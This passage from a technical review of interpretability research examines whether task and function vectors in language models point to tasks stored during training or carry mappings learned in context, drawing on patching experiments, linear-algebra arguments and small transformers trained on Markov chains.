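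Mixed vectors, which use heads chosen with one kind of prompt (demonstrations or instructions) and those heads' outputs on the other, all did worse than matched vectors. But the instruction heads usually did better with outputs from demonstrations than the demonstration heads did with outputs from instructions. So the instruction heads carry some usable information about the task even when the prompt has only demonstrations, although other heads matter more there.

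Davidson and colleagues say that their method didn't find a common representation, but that they can't prove there is none. They didn't test Hendel's task vectors, which copy the whole hidden state and could include a shared part that 20 heads leave out. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, found that task vectors do carry over between quite different presentations. They patched vectors from text demonstrations into prompts that asked about an image. Average accuracy on three visual question-answering tasks was 0.69, compared with 0.36 for vectors from image demonstrations and 0.52 for image demonstrations in the prompt.

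Luo, Darrell and Bar also derived task vectors from instructions. When they averaged an instruction vector with one from demonstrations, they needed fewer demonstrations. They think this is because the instruction defines the task in general terms while the demonstrations clarify what an answer should look like. If they're right, a vector from demonstrations contains at least the relation and the form of the answer.

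### The same relation in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tried to separate these two. They tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals and causes with their effects, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions answered with an option's letter. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

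They ranked the heads in two ways. The first was Todd and colleagues' patching score, averaged over all the formats, which selects the heads for function vectors. The second was a measure of how consistently a head represents a relation. For every pair of prompts, they computed the cosine similarity of the head's outputs. They also gave each pair a 1 if both prompts showed the same relation, in whatever format, and a 0 if they didn't. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

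$$\text{score}(a) = \rho\big(\text{similarity of outputs},\ \text{same relation or not}\big).$$

For instance, an antonym question in French and a multiple-choice antonym question form a pair labeled 1. Two multiple-choice questions, one about antonyms and one about plurals, form a pair labeled 0. A head scores highly if its outputs are more alike for pairs labeled 1 than for pairs labeled 0. Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the top-scoring heads and called the sum a *concept vector*.

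The two rankings pick out mostly different heads. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 20 heads for patching and the top 20 for consistency had none in common, and the two top-100 lists shared only 6. The overlap was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, nearly three times as many as expected by chance.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Within one question type, their mean cosine similarity was 0.90 in the largest Llama model. Concept vectors grouped by relation rather than question type, although some trace of the question type remained. This grouping partly results from how Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads, so the experiments that insert the vectors are stronger evidence.

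For these they wrote prompts that mixed three demonstrations of one relation with two of translation from English to French, and tried to push the model towards the first relation. One prompt ended with the query "salty". Without intervention, the large Llama model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. This is what antonym vectors from each format changed:

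| Format the vector came from | Largest increase with function vector | Largest increase with concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | the start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French questions led to a French antonym, and the one from multiple-choice questions led to the bracket before an option's letter. Across relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but concept vectors lost less of their effect when the formats differed. Function vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations more likely by almost as much as those from French prompts did. The vectors seem to contain a general signal for translation or for a foreign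 language, rather than one for French in particular.

The strength of the intervention may exaggerate these side effects. Opiełka and colleagues built the vectors for this model from five heads and multiplied them by 10, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs at normal strength. Multiplying by 10 could easily turn a small tendency to open a bracket into the model's top prediction.

Concept vectors, however, have almost no effect on a zero-shot prompt, where nothing else indicates the task. In the mixed prompts, some demonstrations already showed antonyms, so a concept vector only had to strengthen an existing signal. A variant of the experiment supports this explanation. When the prompt contained Spanish antonyms, concept vectors from English questions made the model more likely to answer with the Spanish antonym, apparently because the vector supplied the relation while the prompt determined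 the language.

Concept vectors therefore aren't sufficient to trigger a task, but the attention heads they come from could still be necessary, and only ablating those heads would show whether they are. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the relation while others carry it out, or that they may be a backup.

### How different the formats really are

Function vectors that are nearly orthogonal can still help a model do the same task. Opiełka and colleagues took heads' average outputs from multiple-choice prompts and patched them into prompts with open-ended English questions and mismatched demonstrations. Patching the strongest head raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 23 percentage points, even though function vectors from the two formats have a cosine similarity near zero. When they patched from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, the largest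 increase was only 2 points. That may be because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter that depends on the order of the options, and an average over open-ended questions can't contain that letter.

Nadaf provides more evidence that a vector's geometry poorly predicts its effect. For each task, Nadaf extracted vectors from eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tested each vector on the other seven templates. Beyond what the task itself explained, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well a vector transferred. Nadaf also cites earlier work that found over 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code.

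In these tests the vectors transferred well to other templates. For the Llama base model, the antonym vector scored 73.8% in its own template and 74.4% in the others. The score for Spanish translation fell from 83.3% to 65.6%, the largest drop for that model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors capture an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style.

A simpler explanation for good transfer between templates is that the vector mostly makes the model give a short, direct answer. Every template names its task, so the prompt specifies the task, such as producing an antonym, even without the vector. Nadaf also computed each vector by subtracting runs without demonstrations from runs with them. Both kinds of run contained the template, so much of the task information may have cancelled out. Good transfer would then be weak evidence that the vector encodes the relation. The prompts that Opiełka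 and colleagues used are a harder test because they never name the relation.

### What follows for the stored task

The evidence supports three kinds of content, though not equally in every vector: output type, format, and some information about the relation. Many function vectors hold output type, since they decode to cities or plural nouns, and for capitals the top 100 tokens alone reproduce much of the vector's effect. The bracket and the French antonyms show that vectors can also hold format. Some information about the relation must be present because antonyms and synonyms are the same type of output, and a vector that encoded only "English adjective" couldn't lead from "salty" to "sweet" instead of "briny". Within multiple-choice prompts, where the format is constant, the outputs of the heads that matter in all three formats still group by relation.

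This makes the simplest version of task recognition unlikely. If a model stored one entry for "antonym", every prompt that demonstrates antonyms should retrieve that entry and produce roughly the same vector. The demonstrations instead produce something closer to "antonym, as an open-ended question in English". Opiełka and colleagues therefore propose writing the function vector as $a(f, \phi)$, which depends on the format $\phi$ as well as the function $f$.

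A model can select a format it already knows, just as it selects a relation it already knows. Seven relations in three formats make 21 combinations, and choosing among them takes $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits instead of $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$. The extra 1.6 bits identify a format the model has seen many times, and contain no input-output pair. Opiełka and colleagues write that function vectors "directly store content", but the content they point to is brackets and foreign words, and a bracket doesn't specify that the opposite of "salty" is "sweet".

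A test for a learned mapping would have to keep the format and output type fixed and change only the pairing. For example, two prompts could use the same letters and arrows, with a → q and b → f in one and a → f and b → q in the other. A model that recognised only the format and output type couldn't distinguish these prompts. If each prompt's vector made the model give that prompt's answers for "a" and "b" without any demonstrations, the vectors would have to contain the pairs themselves.

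## How later layers use the vector, and which mappings it fails to carry

A vector that only identifies a task is useless unless the later layers already store the mapping. Those layers' response to the vector gives some evidence of whether they do, as do the mappings on which the method fails.

### What is left to do after the insertion

Function vectors stop working when they are added later than roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that components in the middle layers carry out the task, because a vector that directly turned "big" into "small" should work just as well near the end. In the Llama 2 family, the largest models show both the strongest effects and the steepest drop.

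The drop shows roughly where the model reads the vector, but not how much of the mapping those layers supply. A vector that held a table of input-output pairs for the middle layers to read would be equally useless after those layers had run.

It may also be a property of extracted vectors. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that vectors trained on correct answers work at arbitrary layers and positions. It also finds that a vector's effect passes through the model largely linearly. Subsequent layers rotate a vector added at an early layer towards directions that favour the relevant labels, but mostly lengthen one added at a late layer.

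This need not contradict Todd and colleagues' conclusion, because an effect can be linear in the vector and still depend on the query. In linear regression, the prediction is $\theta \cdot x$, so doubling $\theta$ doubles the prediction, but the prediction for a given $\theta$ still depends on $x$. Later layers can therefore do most of the computation even when the effect is linear in the vector.

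Han et al., in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, describe in-context learning as encoding followed by decoding. The model first turns the demonstrations into a distinct representation of the task, then applies a procedure that depends on that representation. They examined Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and found that the quality of the encoding predicts how well a model performs in context. Fine-tuning the earlier layers could improve performance more than fine-tuning the later ones. This suggests that the later layers can often do the task already and that the weak point is identifying it, but the support is only mild because fine-tuned early layers might also learn to do part of the task themselves.

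### When a relation is a fixed offset

Todd and colleagues also argued that no fixed offset between words can produce antonyms in both directions. If "hot" is at 1 on a temperature scale and "cold" is at −1, getting from hot to cold takes an offset of −2, and getting back takes +2. Multiplying by −1 would work both ways, but some part of the network would have to do the multiplying.

The same problem affects any cyclic relation. Seven steps of "next day" lead from Monday back to Monday, so an offset $v$ for "next day" would have to satisfy $7v = 0$. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from a mixture of days, months, letters and numbers. Both vectors raised zero-shot accuracy significantly in GPT-J and in all sizes of Llama 2. GPT-J normally repeats the inputs "Sunday", "December" and "z". With the "next item" vector added at layer 9, it answered "Monday",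 "January" and "a".

Some relations do behave like addition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters name capital cities, convert words to upper case and form past tenses. For a variety of such tasks, a key part of the mechanism was a simple additive update, which the multilayer perceptrons typically applied.

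Nothing in the offset argument forbids this, because a country has a capital but a capital doesn't have a capital. In an invented example with two coordinates, let the first identify the nation and the second be 0 for a country and 1 for its capital:

| | Start | Add (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | (3, 0) | (3, 1) = Warsaw |
| China | (5, 0) | (5, 1) = Beijing |

Adding the same vector, (0, 1), to any country's representation gives the representation of its capital. This works only because the model already gives each country and its capital the same first coordinate, as it does for Poland and Warsaw. The vector therefore encodes the relation "capital of" but none of the individual pairs, which are encoded in how the model represents the words.

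Todd and colleagues report that offsets of this kind work best in later layers and do almost nothing in early ones, the reverse of function vectors. The two could be successive stages, in which a function vector reaches the middle layers and causes a later perceptron to add the offset, at least for relations as simple as capitals. This is a conjecture, but under either mechanism the model learned the pairs in training.

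### A task vector as one blended demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose more specifically that the later layers treat an injected task vector as a single demonstration, blended from the ones in the original prompt. They first called this the "Linear Combination Conjecture", then renamed it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the 2026 conference version.

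The theory starts from a linear transformer, a toy model that doesn't normalise attention weights and is therefore much easier to analyse. Each prompt has its own random matrix $W$. Its demonstrations are pairs $x_i \to y_i$ with $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model must predict $Wx$ for the query $x$.

Earlier theoretical work had shown that the best single attention layer for this problem performs one step of gradient descent. Start from the guess $W' = 0$ and the squared error $\tfrac12 \sum_i \lVert y_i - W'x_i \rVert^2$. Its gradient at that point is $-\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

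$$W' = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top.$$

This has the same form as the lookup table for a → q and b → f in the discussion of additive vectors, with one product per demonstration.

Dong and colleagues then split every demonstration into three tokens: the input, a blank that stands for the arrow, and the output. They prove that the training loss has critical points, settings of the weights at which its gradient vanishes, where the first layer writes a weighted blend of all the demonstrations into each arrow. Up to constants, the blend consists of

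$$\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i.$$

If an experimenter moves this blend into a prompt without demonstrations, the remaining layers receive only one pair, $\bar{x} \to \bar{y}$, and the gradient step gives $W' = \eta\, \bar{y}\bar{x}^\top$.

With the demonstrations in view, the model adds up products. With the vector, it multiplies sums, and that loses the pairing. For a → q and b → f with equal weights, the blended demonstration gives

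$$(c_q + c_f)(c_a + c_b)^\top = c_q c_a^\top + c_f c_b^\top + c_q c_b^\top + c_f c_a^\top,$$

where $c_a$ is the code for the letter "a", and so on. The first two terms are the demonstrated pairs. The last two pair each letter with the wrong partner, at the same strength. A prompt with a → f and b → q would produce an identical vector. So if real task vectors are blends of this kind, they can't hold an arbitrary table of pairs, however many numbers they contain.

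Training could stop at a critical point, but it isn't guaranteed to. Dong and colleagues trained small linear transformers and found that the weights did match the predicted structure. They also moved the arrow's state into zero-shot prompts, where it worked about as well as one real demonstration.

The toy model doesn't need the blend, since models trained with and without arrow tokens reached nearly the same error. In the theory, the blends become useful only if training randomly deletes tokens, because they then serve as backups for demonstrations that might be deleted. Dong and colleagues suggest that other disturbances could play the same role in language models trained without such deletions. In this theory, then, the vector is enough to trigger a task, although the model could do the task without it.

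In a real model, they used gradients to estimate which attention links matter for the answer. At layer 10, each output mostly attended to its own pair. At layer 12, the final arrow attended broadly to all the outputs, just before layer 13, where injection works best. This agrees with the order that Bakalova and colleagues had found by cutting connections, but it doesn't show that the arrow receives a blended demonstration.

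### Mappings that run both ways

The blend leads to a prediction about which tasks should fail. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. The matrix $\bar{y}\bar{x}^\top$ has rank one because it turns every input into a multiple of $\bar{y}$.

Let the letter "a" be $(1, 0)$ and "A" be $(0, 1)$. These matrices change the case of a letter:

$$
\text{upper} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
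\text{lower} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\text{switch} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The first sends "a" to "A" and has rank one. The second does the reverse and also has rank one. The third does both, so its outputs point in two directions and it has rank two. Blending "a → A" and "A → a" into one demonstration with equal weights gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

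which gives "a" and "A" the same score whichever letter goes in. Making one weight larger than the other, with both positive, fixes one direction and breaks the other.

Dong and colleagues prove the general version. If a rank-one matrix sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, then both must be multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings a rank-one matrix can perform are therefore copying ($y = x$) and negation ($y = -x$).

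The test used Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Each two-way task combined an ordinary task with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Every query still has one right answer. In each table cell, the first number is the accuracy with demonstrations in the prompt and the second is the accuracy with the task vector.

| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
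| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present to gerund | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Present to past perfect | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

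On average, the vector kept about 95% of the accuracy when the task ran forwards, 90% when it ran backwards and only 61% when it ran both ways. With letters, the model gave the right letter in the wrong case about half the time, as expected from the small matrix. The two predicted exceptions also appeared. Copying reached an accuracy of 0.98 with the vector, and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as the case $y = -x$, reached 0.73, compared with 0.83 with demonstrations.

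Three of the eight tasks are weak evidence, because the model scored only 0.52 to 0.55 on them even with the demonstrations in the prompt. The upper and lower case task is much stronger evidence, because Llama-7B did it perfectly from the demonstrations and lost nearly half its accuracy with the vector.

Taken literally, though, rank is probably not the right explanation. A rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of one vector, so it couldn't send "a" to "A" and "b" to "B" either, unless the vectors for the two capitals lay on the same line. Yet the task vector capitalised letters with 91% accuracy. The days of the week are an even clearer case, since "next day" has seven different outputs and Todd and colleagues' vector still led GPT-J from Sunday to Monday. On the successful tasks, the later layers must be supplying the individual answers from their weights, which the linear model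 cannot represent.

A simpler explanation for both the failures and the successes is that the vector selects a relation the model already stores. Applying "opposite of" or "next item" repeatedly can lead back to the starting word, but each is a single, familiar relation, so one vector is enough to select it. "Put English words into French and French words into English" combines two familiar relations, and the input language determines which one applies. If the model doesn't store that combination as a unit, a vector that selects one relation will give wrong answers for half the queries. This explanation also covers antonyms without assuming that a model represents "sad" as the negative of "happy". Dong and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between this explanation and theirs.

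The extraction method may have contributed as well. Hendel and colleagues extract the vector from a prompt that ends in a dummy query. If that query is "B", the model has to produce "b", and the state at the arrow may already favour lower case when the experimenter copies it. Such a vector would give the right answer when inserted after "D" but the wrong one after "d". Accuracy near 50% would then result from the choice of dummy query, even if the model represented the full two-way rule somewhere else. Scoring queries that match the dummy query's case separately from those that don't would show how much this matters.

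### Adding several vectors

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several should act as several. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-13B by replacing the state at every arrow in a few-shot prompt, each with a vector from a different prompt. These are the accuracies on two-way tasks:

| Real demonstrations in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 8.3% | 44.8% | 56.5% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
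| Vector at the last arrow | 50.7% | 60.4% | 62.4% | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| Vectors at all arrows | | 61.8% | 64.5% | 68.1% | 72.5% |

Using several vectors instead of one added 1.3 to 2.1 points here, which is small compared with what the first vector adds. It helped less on other tasks, and on linguistic ones it did slightly worse than a single vector in three of the four settings. The real demonstrations stayed in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether several vectors could carry a two-way mapping by themselves.

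The same results can be used to check the claim that a vector is worth one demonstration. On knowledge tasks such as capitals, the vector with no demonstrations reached 68.8%, very close to the 69.5% reached with one demonstration and no vector. On linguistic tasks, the vector reached 85.2%, while one demonstration gave 56.2% and three gave 84.0%. The vector came from a prompt with ten demonstrations and evidently keeps more information than a typical one of them provides. "Representative demonstration" is therefore a better name for it than the original name, but a representative demonstration of a familiar task is hard to distinguish from a pointer to that task.

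### Rules that no single demonstration can fix

Some rules inherently need many demonstrations. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*, compared such a rule with the capitals task in LLaMA-7B. The prompts contained strings of one to ten random characters, and the model had to answer 0 for strings shorter than six characters and 1 for the rest, as in "wkc → 0, fezffgghijk → 1, niaps →".

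This rule contains only about 4.2 bits of information, because nine places to put the boundary and two ways to assign the labels make 18 possible rules. A permutation of the alphabet contains 88 bits. But each demonstration supplies only part of the rule. For example, "wkc → 0" rules out nine of the 18 possibilities. One demonstration raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%, while accuracy on string length passed 80% only after more than seven demonstrations.

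Zheng and colleagues copied the state at the final arrow into a prompt with uninformative demonstrations. For capitals, this worked as well as real demonstrations, provided the copied state came from a prompt with at least three of them. For string length, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They then patched the answer tokens instead, the 0s and 1s that follow the strings. They took the state at each answer from a prompt with correct demonstrations and wrote it into a prompt with other strings and random answers. In the middle layers, this restored much of the model's accuracy, and patching more demonstrations restored more. It also worked for capitals, but at different layers. The task information was first at the answer tokens and then converged on the final arrow. Zheng and colleagues did not see this shift for string length.

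They repeated the comparison with other rules:

| Rule for answering 1 | Demonstrations in view | Averaged task vector | Answer tokens patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over five characters (only "a" and "b") | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| Over five characters (all letters) | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number at least as large as first, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 51% | 53% |
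| The same, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 56% | 61% |

Zheng and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that task vectors do not exist for rules like these. On the simpler strings, demonstrations beat guessing by 28 points. The averaged task vector kept 11 of those points, and patching all the answer tokens kept 16. On digits, the task vector did slightly better than patching the answer tokens, but the model was poor at that task anyway. The averaged vectors also beat vectors from single prompts by 1 to 7 points on every rule, so noise in the individual vectors explains some of the shortfall.

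It is less clear what the answer tokens hold. The final token might compare the query's length with each demonstration's and use the answers of the closest matches, in which case no part of the model would represent the boundary. To test whether the answer tokens carry the lengths, Zheng and colleagues found the directions that encode string length there and removed them. This hurt accuracy badly in the early layers but hardly at all in the middle ones, where patching works best. They infer that the answer tokens hold an abstraction of the rule by that stage. However, the tokens may still have encoded length in directions the method didn't remove, and the study covers only one model.

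In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) looked for the limits of task vectors using 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each, compared with the 18 tasks in Hendel and colleagues' original experiment. In Llama-3-8B, an intermediate layer again worked best, but success varied a lot with the type of task, and complex tasks seemed to depend on several vectors for different subtasks.

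With this many tasks, the failures probably don't come from a few odd examples. But needing several vectors does not by itself show that they contain newly learned mappings. To translate a sentence and then put the result in capitals, for example, the model might use one pointer for translation and another for capitals, at different points in its answer. Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token outputs, so their experiments could not have shown this.

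### What a failed patch can mean

A failure at the final arrow has several possible causes, which accuracy alone can't distinguish. The method may have missed a vector that the model does use. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that in small transformers trained on regression problems, a vector from one prompt gave random performance, but averaging over more prompts restored performance. Testing only the single-prompt vector would have suggested that the model had no task vector. Trained vectors show that later layers can use vectors that extraction doesn't find, but they don't show that demonstrations produce such vectors.

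The task representation may also be spread over several positions, as it seems to be for string length. In that case, copying one token's state would move only part of the representation. Wang and colleagues' finding that contributions add up at the final token does not cover information that never reaches that token.

Or the model may have no separate representation of the rule and instead compute each answer directly from the demonstrations, in which case averaging would not help. This cause is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out the other two.

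None of these causes involves learning a new task. Llama-7B switches the case of letters using what it learned about the alphabet in training, and a model that stored all 18 string-length rules would still need several demonstrations to select the right one. In both cases, the vector at the final arrow could fail even if the model only selected and combined what it had learned in training. A failed patch shows that this vector, inserted in this way, is not enough to trigger the task. Determining whether the model learned the mapping from the demonstrations also requires knowing what its weights already encoded.

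A patch can also raise accuracy when the vector encodes the wrong task. The LessWrong post *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* describes vectors meant to encode moving forward by $k$ months, extracted from Llama-3.2-3B using prompts that contained only a few different months. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), and injecting them tripled zero-shot accuracy. But they actually encoded naming a month next to the one in the query, whatever the value of $k$. Vectors extracted using the full set of months were slightly less consistent, at 0.98, so the usual stability check would have favoured the wrong ones.

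## Small transformers trained on a known set of tasks

Nobody has a full list of the tasks a language model learned from ordinary text, which makes patching results hard to interpret. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on tasks they generate themselves. They know every task the model could have stored, and they can generate new ones of the same kind. They can also calculate what a perfect recogniser of stored tasks and a perfect learner would each predict, then check which predictions the model's are closer to.

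### Markov chains as tasks

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) used random Markov chains. A Markov chain moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain has ten states and is defined by a table of transition probabilities. The ten probabilities for each current state must add up to 1, so the table contains 10 × 9 = 90 free numbers.

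They generated a fixed set of $K$ chains and trained a transformer to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states. The transformer had only two layers and a 64-dimensional hidden state. Each sequence came from one chain, with no label to identify the chain. The sequences resemble few-shot prompts. Each step from one state to the next is a demonstration, and the last state is the query. The demonstrations are noisy because the same state can lead to different successors.

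The model can predict well in two ways. It can identify which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has stored for that chain, which is task recognition. Or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which is task learning. Recognition needs a shorter sequence but fails on chains outside the training set, so Gibson and colleagues also tested the models on newly generated chains. These differ from the training chains only in their 90 numbers. The states and the random procedure that produces the tables are the same.

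Pairs of consecutive states matter for both methods because state frequencies alone can't distinguish some sequences. For example, ABABAB… and AABBAABB… contain A and B equally often but have different transitions. For every value of $K$, the models used only frequencies at first and began using transitions later in training.

### A task vector made by averaging pairs

When $K$ was small, the models memorised the chains. To trace the circuit responsible, Gibson and colleagues replaced what one component passes to another with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. The circuit has four steps:

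1. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position.
2. The first perceptron turns each pair of neighbouring states into an embedding $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
3. The second attention layer averages these embeddings over the whole sequence.
4. The second perceptron combines the average with the current state and produces the prediction.

In symbols, the average $\varphi_n$ and the predicted probabilities $\hat\pi_n$ are

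$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the last step.

They call $\varphi_n$ a task vector, and it passes the patching test that gave task vectors their name. When they replaced the vector from a chain-A sequence with one from a chain-B sequence, the model predicted the next state from the original sequence's current state, but used chain B's probabilities.

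The embedding $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. If it were a sum $f(s_{i-1}) + g(s_i)$, its average would be the average of $f$ plus the average of $g$, which depend only on how often each state occurs. ABABAB… and AABBAABB… would then give nearly the same vector. Dong and colleagues' blended demonstration loses the pairing because it averages inputs and outputs separately. The circuit here avoids this problem because a perceptron combines the states in each pair nonlinearly before the averaging.

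Gibson and colleagues also measured how much information the vector contains about which chain produced the sequence. This rose during training towards $\log_2 K$, which is 6 bits for $K = 64$. The result doesn't show whether the vector only points to the chain or contains its whole table of probabilities. Six bits are enough to identify a chain and far too few to specify 90 probabilities, but $\log_2 K$ is the highest possible score on this measure. A vector that contained the whole table would also identify the chain, so it would score 6 bits too.

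Two other findings are better evidence. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders on the vectors and concluded that the vectors encode how probable each stored chain is, rather than the transition frequencies in the sequence. The memorising models also predicted new chains poorly. If the second perceptron could read an arbitrary table from the vector, they would not have done so.

### Looking up transitions in the sequence

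When the training set contained many chains, the model formed a different circuit from the same components. The first attention layer again brings the previous state to each position. The second attends to positions whose previous state matches the current one and averages the states there. If the sequence so far has gone from state 3 to state 7 six times and to state 1 twice, and is now in state 3, the circuit predicts state 7 with a probability of about 75% and state 1 with about 25%.

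This is an induction head that averages over all the matches instead of copying one. It works as well for new chains as for training chains because it doesn't use any information about specific chains stored in the weights.

The circuit also learns a new mapping from the context without ever putting the whole mapping into one vector, so there is no task vector to extract. The second layer's output contains only the estimated probabilities for leaving the current state, which are one of the table's ten rows. Patching that output into a sequence that ends in a different state would give the model the wrong row.

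### Why the number of tasks matters

The switch between the two circuits is sharp, and Gibson and colleagues estimate that it occurs at about 94 chains. The outcome depends on chance near that number. In 64 training runs with 94 chains, some models formed the induction circuit early and others never formed it.

Their explanation is that the circuits compete during training. Suppose the model's prediction mixes those of two circuits, with a weight $\vartheta$ between 0 and 1 that training adjusts:

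$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\, \hat\pi_a + (1 - \vartheta)\, \hat\pi_b, \qquad \frac{d\vartheta}{dt} \propto \hat\pi_a - \hat\pi_b.$$

Here $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$ are the probabilities that the circuits assign to the actual next state. Whichever circuit is ahead gains weight, and the other then receives smaller updates, so an early lead tends to grow even if the other circuit would have been better in the end. The induction circuit forms in about the same number of training steps whatever $K$ is, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains, so above a certain $K$ the induction circuit forms first.

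Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the speed of each circuit. Slowing down the induction circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the second perceptron the true identity of the chain raised the threshold tenfold. Both changes favour memorisation, so these increases are consistent with the explanation.

Many models trained on more than 94 chains first generalised and then, with more training, began to memorise, which improved their predictions on training chains but worsened them on new ones. The more chains there were, the longer this took. By extrapolating the delay, Gibson and colleagues estimate that beyond about 7,000 chains the model never memorises. Extrapolating from the fraction of chains that the models had memorised gives about 5,000. Nobody has observed this upper threshold directly, because a model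 that hasn't memorised yet might still do so with more training.

They attribute the upper limit mainly to the second perceptron, which must turn the vector into transition probabilities. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from this perceptron lowered the limit by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first perceptron hardly changed it. The sizes involved make this explanation plausible. The vector can be small because it only points to a task stored elsewhere, and choosing among 7,000 chains takes less than 13 bits. But the chains' tables contain 630,000 free probabilities, and the second perceptron in the full model has only about 33,000 weights.

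### The averaging circuit can also learn

The simplified circuit shows that a model can use averaging for learning, not only for recognition, and can learn without induction. Gibson and colleagues gave the circuit's first perceptron the neighbouring pairs directly and let the model only average the resulting embeddings, so it couldn't form an induction head. When it had enough training chains and a task vector of roughly 100 numbers or more, it still predicted new chains about as well as the best possible learner.

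One hundred is the number of possible pairs of states, and it is easy to see why that is enough. Suppose each pair $(a, b)$ has its own coordinate in the embedding. The average $\varphi_{ab}$ is then the share of steps that went from $a$ to $b$, and the estimated probability of going from $a$ to $b$ is

$$\hat P(b \mid a) = \frac{\varphi_{ab}}{\sum_{b'} \varphi_{ab'}}.$$

If 6% of all steps went from state 3 to state 7 and 8% of all steps started from state 3, the estimate is 75%. Such a vector encodes the whole mapping and would make the model follow a chain that was never in the training data.

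The same simplified model memorised the training chains when there were few of them, even when its vector was large enough to hold the complete table. The number of tasks had a similar effect in the full transformer when Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend equally to every position and made the hidden state large enough.

So finding a task vector doesn't prove that the model retrieves a stored task, even if patching the vector switches the task. In both regimes, a vector averaged from chain B's pairs would make the model predict like chain B. The regimes give different results only when chain B is new. But the full transformer generalised with an induction circuit when it was free to form one, and used the averaging circuit to generalise only when the experimenters prevented this. This shows that a task vector can carry a learned mapping, but gives no reason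 to think that it usually does.

### Stored tasks as corners of a triangle

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked more closely at what the hidden states contain while the task is still uncertain. They used Markov chains, now with six states; biased dice, where each task is a set of six probabilities and each sequence is a series of rolls; and linear regression, where each task is a set of six weights. Their transformers had six layers, or 16 for regression.

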